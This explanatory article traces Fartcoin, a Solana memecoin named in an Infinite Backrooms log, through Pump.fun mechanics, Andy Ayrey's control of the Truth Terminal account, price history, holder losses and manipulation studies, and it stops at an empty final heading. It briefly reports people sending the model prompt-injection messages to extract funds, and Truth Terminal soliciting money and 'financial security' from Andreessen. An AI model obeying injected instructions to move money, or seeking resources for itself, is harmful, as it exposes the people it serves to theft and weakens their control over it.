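# Fartcoin: the Solana memecoin that began as a suggestion by the AI account Truth Terminal

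## What are Fartcoin, memecoins and Truth Terminal?

Fartcoin is a joke cryptocurrency that an unidentified person launched on the Solana blockchain on 18 October 2024. People outside crypto noticed it because its market value passed $1 billion two months later, despite its name and its lack of any use beyond trading. The name came from a published conversation between two AI language models. One of them, Truth Terminal, had its own account on X (formerly Twitter) and a following among crypto traders.

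### Memecoins, Solana and wallets

A memecoin is a cryptocurrency based on a joke or an internet meme. Unlike a share, it gives its owner no claim on a company's profits, so its price depends on how many other people want it, and that depends mostly on attention. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attributes memecoin prices to community hype, social media activity and celebrity endorsements. Dogecoin, an early example, reached a market value of $80 billion in 2021, according to *Bridging Culture and Finance* (Long, Wong and Cai, 2025).

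The philosopher Seth Lazar says people buy memecoins hoping for a fast gain from being early to the next thing everyone looks at. In *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (2024), he describes memecoins as a way to put a price on how well an idea spreads. Marino, Naviglio and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens*, compare the trading to John Maynard Keynes's "beauty contest", a newspaper competition in which entrants win by guessing which faces the other entrants will choose. Similarly, someone may buy a coin they think is worthless because they expect somebody else to pay more for it.

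Fartcoin and most coins like it trade on Solana, a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many independent computers keep in agreement and that anyone can read. Solana is cheap to use and fast, adding a block of transactions about every 400 milliseconds, compared with roughly 12 seconds for Ethereum, an older and larger rival. Traders on Solana generally pay for memecoins in SOL, the blockchain's own currency.

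They hold both in wallets. A wallet is an address on the blockchain whose contents are public, but only someone with the matching secret key can move them. The ledger shows what each address bought and sold, and when, but not who owns it. One person can have many addresses, so when Marino and colleagues found 2.6 million trading addresses in a single month's data, they warned that the number of people was probably lower. Anyone can also send coins to an address without asking its owner. Blake Dodge reported in Pirate Wires in March 2025 that fans and scammers had sent coins to Truth Terminal's wallet, hoping that the publicity would push up the coins' price.

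### A launch on Pump.fun, step by step

Fartcoin's creator used Pump.fun, a website that opened in January 2024 and lets people make a Solana memecoin without writing code. According to Long and colleagues, its users had launched more than a million coins by September of that year.

The creator chooses a name, a ticker symbol and a picture, and pays a few dollars at most. The site's program then mints one billion coins. *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (2025) describes a launch with no presale and no allocation to a team, so a creator who wants coins has to buy them, but can buy first.

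Trading starts at once, and buyers deal with the program instead of with each other. The program sets the price by a formula known as a bonding curve. Marino and colleagues give its parameters as of September 2025. Of the billion coins, 793.1 million go on sale and the program holds back 206.9 million for later. It then calculates prices as if it were running a pool that already contained 30 SOL and 1.073 billion coins. The 30 SOL do not exist, and neither do 279.9 million of those coins. They are there so that the formula has somewhere to start. The rule is

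x · y = k

where x is the SOL in this partly imaginary pool, y is the coins in it, and k stays fixed at 30 × 1.073 billion, or 32.19 billion. The price of the next coin is x/y. A purchase puts SOL in and takes coins out, so x rises, y falls and the price goes up. A sale does the reverse.

With fees left out (they were 1.25 percent of each trade in 2025), the curve works out like this:

| SOL paid in by buyers | Coins sold | Price of a million coins | Price × one billion coins |
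| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.028 SOL | 28 SOL |
| 20 | 429 million | 0.078 SOL | 78 SOL |
| 50 | 671 million | 0.199 SOL | 199 SOL |
| 85 | 793 million | 0.411 SOL | 411 SOL |

The first 20 SOL spent buys more than half of the coins on sale. The first SOL buys 34.6 million coins, and the last buys about 2.5 million.

When the curve has taken in 85 SOL, it has sold out and the coin "graduates". The program puts the 85 real SOL and the 206.9 million coins it held back into a trading pool on an open exchange. The price doesn't jump, because the pool's opening price (85 divided by 206.9 million) is almost exactly the curve's final price (115 divided by 279.9 million). In late 2024 this was Raydium, a Solana exchange where software runs the pools. By September 2025 Pump.fun was sending graduated coins to its own exchange, PumpSwap.

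Sources disagree on the dollar value of this threshold. Long and colleagues put it at a market capitalization (price times number of coins) of $69,000 for the 2024 coins, and Marino and colleagues use about the same figure, while *The Memecoin Phenomenon* gives $100,000. The program measures the threshold in SOL, so the dollar value changes with SOL's price, which probably explains much of the gap. If the 2024 curve had the same parameters, $69,000 corresponds to a SOL price of about $168.

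Few coins reach an open exchange, as Fartcoin did. In Marino and colleagues' month of data, 4,338 out of 655,770 did, or about 0.7 percent. Gafarov (2026), in *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad*, recorded 5,862 graduations against 200,443 launches over 88 hours in late September 2026. That rate is higher, but some of the graduating coins may have launched before the recording began. Of the launches with complete records, 53 percent never held more than 1 SOL.

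The curve favors early buyers. Suppose someone spends 1 SOL on the first 34.6 million coins and sells them just before the curve fills. They receive 12.7 SOL, and all the profit comes from later buyers. Gafarov likewise describes early profit on such a curve as a transfer from those who come later. Because buying sooner is more profitable, traders automate their purchases. Luo and colleagues describe "sniper" bots that buy within the first one to five blocks of a coin's life, which is two seconds at most, and creators who spread their own early purchases over many new wallets so that the buyers look unconnected.

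For this reason, *The Memecoin Phenomenon* overstates the protection Pump.fun's launch rules provide when it credits them with preventing "rug pulls", in which insiders take the money and leave. The rules bar free allocations to insiders. In the 2024 version, Pump.fun also destroyed the claim on the Raydium pool, so no one could simply withdraw the money in it. But a creator can still buy first through ten wallets and sell to the crowd without breaking any of these rules.

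### Why market capitalization is not money

News reports nearly always state a memecoin's size as its market capitalization, which is easily mistaken for money that somebody has. On the curve above, a new coin has a market capitalization of 28 SOL, roughly $4,700 at $168 per SOL, before anyone has bought it. At graduation, its market capitalization is about $69,000, but the program holds only about $14,000 of buyers' money.

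The same thing happens on an open exchange at any scale. For example, if a pool holds 100 million coins and $10 million, and coins × dollars stays constant, the price is $10 million divided by 100 million, or $0.10 per coin. With a total supply of 1 billion coins, the market capitalization is $100 million.

Now a holder sells 100 million coins, valued at $10 million at the last price. The pool then contains 200 million coins. To keep the product constant, its dollars must fall by half, to $5 million, so the seller receives $5 million, ignoring fees. The new price is $5 million divided by 200 million, or $0.025. The $5 million sale has therefore reduced the market capitalization by $75 million, to $25 million.

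If all 900 million coins outside the pool were sold, their holders would receive a total of $9 million for coins worth $90 million on paper. Buyers could double the price from $0.10 to $0.20 by spending only about $4.1 million, which would add $100 million to the market capitalization. A headline about a coin "gaining $100 million" can therefore describe a rise caused by a fairly small amount of new money.

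How much a seller gets depends on liquidity, which is the money available to buy coins without a large fall in the price. In the example, it is the $10 million in the pool. In practice, a big coin trades in several pools and on company-run exchanges at the same time, and a sudden fall can attract new buyers, so a patient seller would usually do better than the one in the example. Small holders can sell at close to the quoted price. But the larger a holding is relative to the liquidity, whether it is in an AI's wallet or anyone else's, the less accurately its paper value reflects what it could be sold for.

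### The Infinite Backrooms and Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal came out of an earlier project by Andy Ayrey, a designer and AI researcher from New Zealand. In early 2024 Ayrey was having long, strange conversations with Claude Opus, a model from the AI company Anthropic. According to Dodge in Pirate Wires, Ayrey wanted to free up the evenings and so wrote a setup in which two copies of the model talked to each other without a human. One had instructions that steered it toward themes like consciousness and self-awareness. The other played the part of a computer, which kept it from responding in its usual manner as a helpful assistant.

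Ayrey put the transcripts on a website in March 2024 and called the project the Infinite Backrooms. It grew to about 9,000 conversations. Ayrey told Dodge that in roughly a third of them, the models drifted toward ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. In one conversation, they wrote a mock scripture about "goatse", an obscene shock image from the early web. This "Goatse Gospel" later became Truth Terminal's favorite subject.

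Truth Terminal is a separate model. Ayrey wanted a sort of clone that could take the human side of those early chats and keep talking to Claude indefinitely. Ayrey took Llama 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta had published for anyone to download, and fine-tuned it on the conversations with Claude Opus. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller body of text, which changes the model itself, whereas prompting only gives a model text to respond to.

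Ayrey said in an interview with Zarinah Agnew of the Collective Intelligence Project that the training data came to "maybe 500 megabytes" (Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*). That is about 80 million words of plain text, so the figure is best treated as a rough recollection. A post on the forum LessWrong, *truth terminal a reconstruction of events*, instead describes the data as about 500 conversations from the Backrooms, plus a paper on the Goatse Gospel that Ayrey had written with Claude's help. The post also names the base model as Llama 3.1, which cannot be right for the earliest version because Truth Terminal was already posting when Meta released Llama 3.1 in late July 2024.

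The clone did not turn out as planned because, according to Dodge, a mistake in Ayrey's code filled the training data with exchanges in which Ayrey had said something that made Claude refuse. The model showed little of Ayrey's thoughtful side and wrote like a crude, attention-seeking teenager from an old web forum, which is a large part of why people followed it.

Dodge dates the X account to July 2024, but Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* (2024) and the LessWrong reconstruction both date its first post to 17 June. The model writes commands into a simulated computer terminal, and one of those commands posts to X. Ayrey filters what goes out. In October 2024 the account endorsed Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a memecoin that an outsider had made from one of its jokes. Fartcoin appeared a week later, when traders were already watching the account for the next memecoin.

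Truth Terminal is a single model derived from Llama. It is often described as two copies of Claude talking to each other, but that is what the Infinite Backrooms originally were. Know Your Meme wrongly says the account runs on Claude 3. The LessWrong post says Ayrey fine-tuned Claude for the Backrooms, but a commenter pointed out that Ayrey had only prompted it.

The confusion is understandable, because Claude wrote much of the text that shaped Truth Terminal, and some of Claude's habits presumably carried over. Truth Terminal also went on to take part in Backrooms conversations. An October 2024 article in the Daily Dot quoted from one that must date from about July, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave Truth Terminal $50,000. In it, Truth Terminal introduced itself by mentioning its 8,500 followers and the grant it had just received, then listed its goals, which included launching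 a token, planting forests and writing fart jokes. Fartcoin's name came from a similar conversation between Truth Terminal and another language model.

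## How did a line in an AI conversation become a traded coin?

Three months before Fartcoin existed, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave Truth Terminal about $50,000 in bitcoin. The grant made the account famous among crypto traders, and the public negotiation over it raised the prospect of a Truth Terminal coin.

### Andreessen's grant

According to the LessWrong reconstruction, Andreessen became interested after Ayrey posted an image of Truth Terminal's plans for spending $5 million. On 8 July 2024 Andreessen wrote "FREE @truth_terminal" on X. Truth Terminal then posted that it was discussing with Andreessen whether he would buy and release it, according to Marlon Ettinger's October 2024 article in the Daily Dot. Andreessen asked whether a grant would do instead.

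Truth Terminal replied with a budget that included a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for adjustments to the model, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" and a stipend for Ayrey. Its plans included a film about the "Goatse Singularity" and a cryptocurrency. Only people who had interacted with the account enough would be able to buy the coin, according to the pitch quoted in Squiffs's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*. Truth Terminal also wrote that it would make money only in line with its core goals, and it listed fart jokes first among them.

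Andreessen sent 0.866 bitcoin to an address the account had posted. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* dates the payment to 9 July.

The model wrote the requests and Andreessen decided to pay, but Ayrey controlled where the money went. DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge* reports that Ayrey confirmed that month that he had created the bitcoin wallet. Ettinger found that whoever held the wallet's key had moved most of the bitcoin through a series of other wallets. Andreessen later described the payment as an unconditional personal research grant to Truth Terminal "and its creator". Protos argues that Andreessen always knew he was funding a person, and that he and Ayrey were playing up a good story.

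Hundreds of people were promoting their own projects to the account, and Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* offers as a "best guess" that Ayrey nudged the model toward Andreessen, its patron. It may not have needed much nudging, since Andreessen was among the account's first few dozen followers, according to Pirate Wires, and he made the first public approach. But Ayrey chose which posts the model answered, so he could have influenced the exchange just by showing it Andreessen's messages.

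### The Fartcoin conversation

Fartcoin's name comes from an Infinite Backrooms log in which Truth Terminal asked how it could raise money. The other model, labeled "Opus-Tutor", asked which of a list of ideas appealed to it most, and Truth Terminal answered "Fartcoin". This account comes from a report by the crypto news site Decrypt, which Fortune (2024) also cites for the coin's origin.

It is unclear which model first wrote the word "Fartcoin". If it was on the list, Opus-Tutor wrote it first and Truth Terminal only picked it. Later accounts mostly credit Truth Terminal, but CoinDesk describes the two models as brainstorming the idea together.

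The date is uncertain too. The conversation must have happened before the coin launched on 18 October. July is a reasonable guess, but only because Truth Terminal's request for fundraising advice resembles the July message that Ettinger quoted, which ended by asking what to do next.

Besides a name, the models produced a plan for the coin. According to Squiffs, in *Fartcoin is the Latest Truth Terminal Memecoin to Soar*, it covered how to divide up the coins, an "Initial Fartcoin Offering", financial services around the coin, marketing and community building. CoinDesk reports that it also included a "FartDAO", an organization whose members would govern the project by voting with their coins, and a collection of NFTs, which are one-of-a-kind digital collectibles.

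CoinDesk treats "truth-terminal" in the log as a character in a conversation between two copies of Claude because the web page describes the experiment that way. That description fits the Infinite Backrooms as Ayrey first built it, before Truth Terminal existed, and may be standard text for the whole site. Ettinger attributed the similar July message to Truth Terminal. The fine-tuned Llama model therefore probably wrote those lines, but the speaker's label alone isn't enough to confirm it.

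The conversation produced only text, and nobody could trade Fartcoin until a person made it. People seem to have searched the logs for coin ideas because GOAT had succeeded.

### GOAT sets the pattern

After the grant, traders expected Truth Terminal to have its own coin. Some "farmed" the account, replying to it often in case this engagement would qualify them to buy. Lazar notes that Ayrey had signaled in August that he intended to do something like this. The account posted once about a planned coin called $TRUTH. Neither Ayrey nor the account had launched a coin by October, when an outsider launched one.

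According to the LessWrong reconstruction, Truth Terminal posted about an imaginary species called Goatseus Maximus at 10:11 p.m. on 10 October. At 11:17 p.m., an X user showed it a newly made coin of that name. At 1:16 a.m., Ayrey asked the model whether it endorsed the coin and would buy any. Twelve minutes later, it answered that it did.

The anonymous creator made the coin, and the model wrote the endorsement after Ayrey raised the subject. Squiffs reports that traders who already owned GOAT were also coaxing the account to talk about it to draw attention to their coins.

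Another X user asked Truth Terminal for a Solana address so people could send it some of the new coin, and it replied with one. The address received about 1.93 million GOAT, or 0.19 percent of the supply. Arkham (2024) says Truth Terminal created the wallet, but DL News reports that Ayrey appears to have set this one up too.

The story that an AI had launched a coin spread on 15 October, when the X account AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes wrote that the agent Andreessen had funded had "spawned" a crypto worth $150 million. Many readers took this to mean that Truth Terminal had made GOAT. Ayrey corrected them on X, writing that Truth Terminal "didn't actually make it" and that someone else had made the coin and then tagged the account. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz's podcast page for *Truth Terminal – The AI Bot That Became a Crypto Millionaire* (2024) calls the chatbot autonomous but also credits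 GOAT to an anonymous developer.

Traders learned from GOAT that text from the project could be worth money, and they had thousands of conversations to search. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* describes one result, a coin called SCOOP. Readers found an outline for it in the logs, including a request that a speaker named Tim hold half the supply. Someone launched the coin and sent that share to Truth Terminal's wallet. The same search of the logs led to Fartcoin.

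### The launch on 18 October

The first Fartcoins appeared on Solana's public record on 18 October 2024, eight days after GOAT. The creator used Pump.fun, which minted its standard supply of one billion coins. CoinDesk gives the creator's address as HyYNVY…54nMFF. The coin's official website links to the Infinite Backrooms log and presents the coin as based on it, but names no founder, team or company.

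According to DL News' *Fartcoin creator missed out on $168m*, the coin's creator spent 2 SOL on about 67 million coins, then sold them all within 30 seconds for just over 5 SOL, making a profit of about $600.

Those numbers closely match the bonding curve. The first 2 SOL spent on a new coin buys 67.1 million coins, so the creator was almost certainly the first buyer. For the same coins to sell for 5 SOL half a minute later, other people must have spent about 20 SOL in between, ignoring fees. Much of that buying probably came from sniper bots, since few people could have found the coin, read the conversation behind it and decided to buy in that time.

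The creator went on to launch hundreds of other coins. DL News counted 446 from the same wallet, including Fartcoin. Some were copies of other people's coins, and several reused Fartcoin's name. The creator always bought each new coin at once and sold within minutes or seconds. This looks like someone producing coins in bulk from whatever names were drawing attention that day. The creator had presumably read the Fartcoin log or seen somebody quote it, but the quick sale suggests that they had no particular faith in the idea and didn't know in advance that Ayrey or Truth Terminal would support it.

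The creator also left out nearly all of the models' plan, keeping only the name and a story to go with it. The coin had an ordinary Pump.fun launch instead of an Initial Fartcoin Offering. CoinDesk found no verifiable details of a voting system, treasury or NFT collection on the coin's official site, and it treats those parts of the log as fiction. The site describes the coin as entertainment with no intrinsic value.

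Truth Terminal helped to invent the idea for Fartcoin, but an unidentified person launched the coin, and Truth Terminal does not run it. CoinDesk found no evidence on the official site that the coin has a governing body. Several descriptions of Fartcoin are therefore wrong. Mateus (2024), in *Fartcoin*, a Know Your Meme entry, calls the coin "purportedly created and run by the AI bot Truth Terminal". Squiffs calls it Truth Terminal's "most recent creation", but explains later in the same article that memecoin traders made it.

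### The coins sent to Truth Terminal

Early buyers of Fartcoin sent some of their coins to Truth Terminal's wallet, which Squiffs describes as a way to pay homage. By the time Fartcoin's market capitalization reached $725 million, the wallet held 2 percent of the supply, more than any other holder.

Two percent is 20 million coins. These were probably all gifts, because Ayrey had announced in October that he would not change the wallet's holdings until there was a transparent process for deciding on them. But the figure is the balance at one moment, so it doesn't show how many people sent coins or how many coins arrived in the first days.

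The gifts could have cost very little. On the bonding curve, 20 million coins cost about 0.6 SOL at the start and 7.7 SOL at the end, or roughly $100 to $1,300 at $168 per SOL. Later buyers on the open exchange would generally have paid more.

For that price, the donors publicly linked the coin to the account that had inspired it. Blockworks compares the wallet to a billboard. By late October, the wallet held more than 300 different coins, most of them with no real value. Some Fartcoin buyers may have meant their gifts sincerely, but those gifts advertised the coin just as effectively.

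Other people had decided what went into Truth Terminal's wallet. Squiffs describes the Fartcoin in it as the AI's "second-largest investment", which wrongly implies that the AI chose to buy it.

### What Ayrey controlled

Accounts differ on how independent Truth Terminal is. Squiffs calls it a profile "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence", and Arkham writes that it can tweet freely and autonomously. But Blockworks reports that Ayrey approved the posts, and Protos stresses that he could change its code or shut it down at any time.

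Ayrey's statements explain part of the disagreement, because they make Truth Terminal sound nearly free of human control. He said that it had written all its tweets itself, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. He had the account's login details but said he did not post from it, and by mid-October 2024 he had deleted only two posts, both showing the goatse image.

But a count of deleted posts doesn't include those Ayrey blocked before they appeared. Lazar reports that Ayrey filtered out racism but let sexual material through, and chose which posts the model would reply to. The model saw only some of what other people wrote. In the March 2025 Pirate Wires interview, Ayrey also mentioned "stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet".

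Ayrey also had a less visible influence. A language model can continue the same text in many different ways, and each continuation is a branch. Ayrey told Agnew that he selected among the branches, found the parts that stood out and generated more text from there. Someone who works this way has a large say in what the text is about, even if they write none of it.

So the claims that the model wrote every tweet and that Ayrey approved them can both be true. How selective he was remains unknown. The published posts can't show whether he usually took the first draft or went through twenty, and his practice could well have changed from day to day.

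Strangers could also push the model toward a subject, which limited the range of responses Ayrey could choose from. After GOAT took off, so many people were promoting coins to the account that he complained that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling". In response, he reconsidered how the model received messages that mentioned it, and eventually built a filter to reduce its dealings with crypto accounts.

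Ayrey controlled the money. Truth Terminal could not sign transactions, so it could not move any coins itself. Ayrey said in October that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a trust or similar legal body. Many people tried to trick the model into sending them funds through prompt injection, which means writing messages with hidden or misleading instructions. Lazar points out that this was futile, because the model could act only through Ayrey.

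Ayrey also reported owning 1.25 million GOAT, which other people had given him, and said he had passed some of his coins on to friends and AI researchers. He said he had not traded since the excitement began because he knew too much about how the system worked for it to be fair. Keeping his holdings small and not trading reduced his conflict of interest but did not remove it, because he chose which posts Truth Terminal answered and owned a coin whose price its posts could raise.

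By January 2025 Ayrey was no longer making the decisions alone. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that he and a finance committee discussed how to manage the wallet without disturbing the market. They accepted an anonymous buyer's offer for some of its Fartcoin and completed the sale on 21 January. Ayrey set up a foundation the same month and said he aimed to eventually make Truth Terminal an autonomous entity, though people would decide when to sell its coins until then.

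## How much was Fartcoin worth, and who gained or lost?

Fartcoin's market capitalization rose from less than $5,000 to about $2.5 billion in three months, then fell by about 95 percent over the next year and a half. People who bought in the first days could make very large profits, while those who bought near the peak and held on have lost nearly all the money they put in.

### The price from October 2024 to August 2026

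CoinMarketCap, a price-tracking site, lists Fartcoin's lowest price as about $0.0000047, on launch day, which is almost exactly the bonding curve's starting price. CoinCheckup, another tracker, lists a low of about two cents on 30 October 2024, when the coin had risen more than 4,000-fold, probably because its records begin later.

In mid-December the price touched $0.89. Jaupi, in *Fartcoin Climbed to a Record Market Cap of $850M*, reported that it was up 137 percent in 30 days, which implies a price of roughly 33 cents in mid-November. On 19 December, McGrath (2024), in *Ew*, published in Fortune, reported a market capitalization of over $1 billion and a high of $1.24 a coin. Fartcoin had nearly doubled that week, even though memecoins as a group had their largest selloff of the year. GOAT's market capitalization had already dropped from $1.3 billion in November to $510 million.

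Fartcoin's price peaked on 19 January 2025, at $2.61 according to CoinMarketCap and $2.62 according to CoinCheckup. CoinGecko's *FARTCOIN Price* gives a peak of $2.48, which may differ because trackers draw on different exchanges. With almost exactly one billion coins in existence, the peak market capitalization was about $2.5 billion to $2.6 billion.

The table compares later prices with the lower peak of $2.48. Its data come from the trackers already named, ChartExchange's *FARTCOIN / United States dollar*, and two market reports, Ryder's (2026) *Fartcoin 1-Day Trading Volume Hits $32.43 Million (FARTCOIN)* and Edgeman's (2026) *Fartcoin Self Reported Market Cap Reaches $133.76 Million (FARTCOIN)*.

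| Date | Price | Market capitalization | Fall from peak | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June or July 2025 | $1.28 | $1.28 billion | 48% | CoinMarketCap |
| 17 September 2025 | $0.88 | $885 million | 64% | ChartExchange |
| About January 2026 | $0.38 | $376 million | 85% | CoinCheckup |
| 25 June 2026 | $0.11 | $111 million | 96% | Ryder |
| 12 August 2026 | $0.13 | $134 million | 95% | Edgeman |

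The price did not fall steadily. CoinCheckup also shows a 52-week low of $0.18, so the coin must have fallen well below its January 2026 price at some point in 2025 and then recovered. To reach its peak again, the coin would have to rise more than 18-fold from its August 2026 price.

### Who made money on Fartcoin

A buyer's gain or loss depended mostly on when they bought and whether they sold. Someone who spent $1,000 in late October 2024, when the price was two cents, would have received about 49,000 coins, worth $122,000 on paper at the peak and about $6,600 in August 2026. Someone who spent $1,000 in mid-November, two months before the peak, and never sold would have had about $400 left by August 2026. At the peak, $1,000 bought 403 coins, which were worth $54 in August 2026.

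The coin's creator sold within 30 seconds and made about $600. At the peak price, their 67 million coins would have been worth $166 million on paper, but the creator could not have sold them for nearly that much. CoinMarketCap puts Fartcoin's liquidity at 6.64 percent of its market capitalization. If the ratio was similar at the peak, the creator's 6.7 percent of the supply would have been worth about as much on paper as all the liquidity, and selling it would have sharply lowered the price.

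CoinMarketCap also counts 161,300 holders. The number of people could be higher, because an exchange can keep thousands of customers' coins at one address. Truth Terminal's wallet was the largest in December 2024. It is unclear how much the other large wallets held combined, or how much the early buyers took out.

Many people traded Fartcoin without ever owning it, using perpetual futures, which are contracts that let traders bet on the coin's price rising or falling. An undated CoinGecko snapshot shows $222 million in open contracts when the coin's market capitalization was $178 million. Daily trading in the contracts was almost 26 times as large as trading in the coin. One side of a contract gains what the other loses, apart from fees, so some traders made money from Fartcoin's fall.

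### Gains and losses on similar coins

The evidence on who gained and lost is better for other coins linked to AI agents. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) examined 11 projects on Solana, each with its own coin and a treasury (a wallet of assets held for the project), and calculated profits and losses for 925,323 wallets that had held the coins. The sample includes GOAT, as Truth Terminal's coin, but not Fartcoin.

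The analysis compared each wallet's balance at the end of each day with its balance the day before. It counted an increase as a purchase at that day's median price and a decrease as a sale. To calculate each wallet's total gain or loss, it matched each sale with the wallet's oldest remaining purchase, then added the paper gain or loss on any coins the wallet still held.

By the end of February 2026, the holders had together lost $191.7 million. At the market's peak, they had unrealized gains of more than $2.4 billion (the paper also gives this peak as $3.85 billion, without explaining the difference). The coins had fallen 93 percent on average from their highs, with a range of 88 to 99 percent, so Fartcoin's 95 percent loss was ordinary for this kind of coin. By comparison, SOL's largest fall during the study was 54 percent.

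About 62 percent of the wallets lost money and 28 percent made a profit. The top 1 percent of the profitable wallets made $1.81 billion, or 81.4 percent of all the gains. This group consisted of 2,590 wallets, about 0.3 percent of all those in the study. These figures imply total gains of about $2.2 billion and total losses of about $2.4 billion. The amount that changed hands was therefore far larger than the net loss.

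The $191.7 million total is uncertain. One project, Aiccelerate DAO, had 9,982 wallets with an average loss of $16,614, or about $166 million altogether. That is more than 85 percent of the total, from about 1 percent of the wallets. A single Aiccelerate wallet accounts for $56.7 million. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a purchase from a transfer or a free allocation. A project insider who received free coins when the price was high would therefore appear to have bought them at that price and lost a large sum.

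The median wallet lost between nothing and about $30, depending on the project. GOAT's holders did better than most, gaining a combined $24.1 million, but 54 percent of them lost money and the top 1 percent of winners took 78 percent of the gains. GOAT is the closest comparison to Fartcoin in the study, but its totals can't be applied to Fartcoin because the two coins peaked at different times and may have had different buyers.

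The treasuries were ahead by $34.3 million on paper, but this did little for holders of the projects' coins. The treasuries mostly owned other coins, and owning a project's coin did not automatically give someone a share of its treasury's earnings. The projects also did less AI trading than their image implied. In a separate survey of ten projects, Yu and colleagues found only three that actively traded with pooled money. Even when the wallets were public, they couldn't tell whether software or a person had started a trade. The team behind ElizaOS, one of the main toolkits for building these agents, told them that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight.

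Yu and Sui work for Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and Zhao works for Ava Labs, a blockchain company. They write that the pattern of gains resembles that of Ponzi schemes, but they attribute it to an immature market, not to platforms deliberately causing losses. Their employers have an interest in that interpretation. The losses are bad publicity for the industry, so Yu, Sui and Zhao are less likely to have exaggerated them.

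### What happened to Truth Terminal's coins

Truth Terminal's 20 million Fartcoins were worth $14.5 million on paper when Fartcoin's market capitalization was $725 million. Their paper value would have reached about $50 million at the January peak if the wallet still held them all. The press estimated that the wallet was worth nearly $40 million at its height, also on paper.

Yu and colleagues list Truth Terminal's assets as $17,485 on 30 November 2025. That figure can't include the 20 million Fartcoins, which had a paper value of about $7.5 million even at the January 2026 price of 38 cents.

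Ayrey and the finance committee may have sold the coins or moved them to another address. Their sale to the anonymous buyer came two days after the January 2025 peak, and Ayrey's foundation could hold the rest. Yu and colleagues may also have counted a different wallet. Their paper says in one place that Truth Terminal provides no blockchain address for checking its trades, but elsewhere includes it among projects with a publicly known treasury address.

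The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that Truth Terminal lost $40 million. The study does report a loss for Truth Terminal's treasury, but its method treats each gift of coins as a purchase at the market price. A later fall in price therefore counts as a loss, even though Truth Terminal paid nothing for the coins.

### Manipulation on Pump.fun

Buyers of a new memecoin also face people who coordinate their trades or fake demand. According to Gafarov, *Meme Coin Factories*, a 2026 study by Szwajcok and colleagues, identified five kinds of manipulation on Pump.fun. Some people wash trade, which means trading with themselves to make a coin look popular. Creators hide behind new addresses, copy other people's coins and manipulate social media, and groups of holders coordinate their selling. Szwajcok and colleagues also found a market in tools for doing all this.

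Fartcoin's creator partly fits this description. The creator also made copycat coins, but used the same wallet for hundreds of launches instead of hiding behind new wallets.

Gafarov's own data, from 88 hours in September 2026, contain 23,710 groups of wallets that appeared to act together. Some groups repeatedly created coins, and others specialized in buying early. Their members bought sooner and took out more money than similarly active wallets, and late buyers lost money overall. Coins with such groups were also more likely to rise and fall quickly, but not when Gafarov compared them only with similar coins. The groups may therefore have picked coins that were going to rise anyway. The data can't show who owned the wallets or whether the owners intended to mislead anyone.

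Copying these groups is not an easy way to profit. Gafarov simulated a trader who bought at the first sign that a group was active, and the trader lost money in all 32 versions of the test. *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pump.fun Meme Coins* (Gafarov, 2026) used a more generous test, in which the trader started each of ten periods from 2024 to 2026 with 1 SOL and knew in advance which teams of creators would do well and when to sell. The account ended above 1 SOL in all eight periods that had a suitable team, but in three of them it held no more than 1 SOL in cash, and the rest was the paper value of coins that had never reached the point at which the trader planned to sell. Without hindsight, a trader could have recognized nine of the 19 teams only after they had launched their last coin.

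Mongardini and Mei, in *A Midsummer Meme's Dream*, examined 34,988 memecoins on four blockchains and found that about 83 percent of those with high returns showed signs of artificial growth, such as wash trading or pushing up the price in a pool that holds little money. A big price rise is therefore weak evidence that many people want a coin. These studies give good reason to suspect manipulation in memecoins generally, but they do not establish that it drove Fartcoin's rise to $1 billion.

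### Legal protection for buyers

In January 2025, buyers filed two related class actions in New York against Baton Corporation, the company behind Pump.fun, and its founders. As DLA Piper's *Meme coins alleged to be securities in two new class actions* (2025) explains, the buyers argue that the memecoins on the site were securities and that Pump.fun should have registered them before selling. In the United States, a company that sells securities to the public generally has to register them and publish information about its business and risks, and buyers can sue if it doesn't.

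On 27 February 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, took the opposite view, saying that typical memecoins are not securities, so sellers don't have to register them and federal securities law does not protect buyers. The staff reasoned that people buy these coins for entertainment and speculation, not for a share in a business whose managers work to make them a profit.

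A staff statement does not bind a court, and the staff warned that calling a product a "memecoin" would not exempt it if it was really a security. Fraud can still be illegal under other federal and state laws. But a Fartcoin buyer who lost money only because the price fell would have little basis for a claim, and the coin's website names no founder or company to sue.

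## Did an AI agent move the market?

The claim that an AI agent moved the market combines three claims: that Truth Terminal supplied the idea for a coin, that its endorsement raised the price, and that it became rich by its own actions. For Fartcoin, only the first is well supported. There is some evidence that the account raised the price of GOAT, but very little that it raised Fartcoin's. Truth Terminal's wealth came almost entirely from gifts, which Ayrey controlled.

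Only the name and the backstory survived from the models' plan, but the idea may have mattered more than that suggests. Wylie Aronow, a cofounder of the NFT company Yuga Labs who owned some Fartcoin, called it the "easiest AI token for a normie to grok" in a post that McGrath quotes, and added that he liked farts. If Aronow was right, much of the coin's appeal came from its name, which originated in a conversation between two language models, though a person could easily have thought of the same joke.

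### Did Truth Terminal promote Fartcoin?

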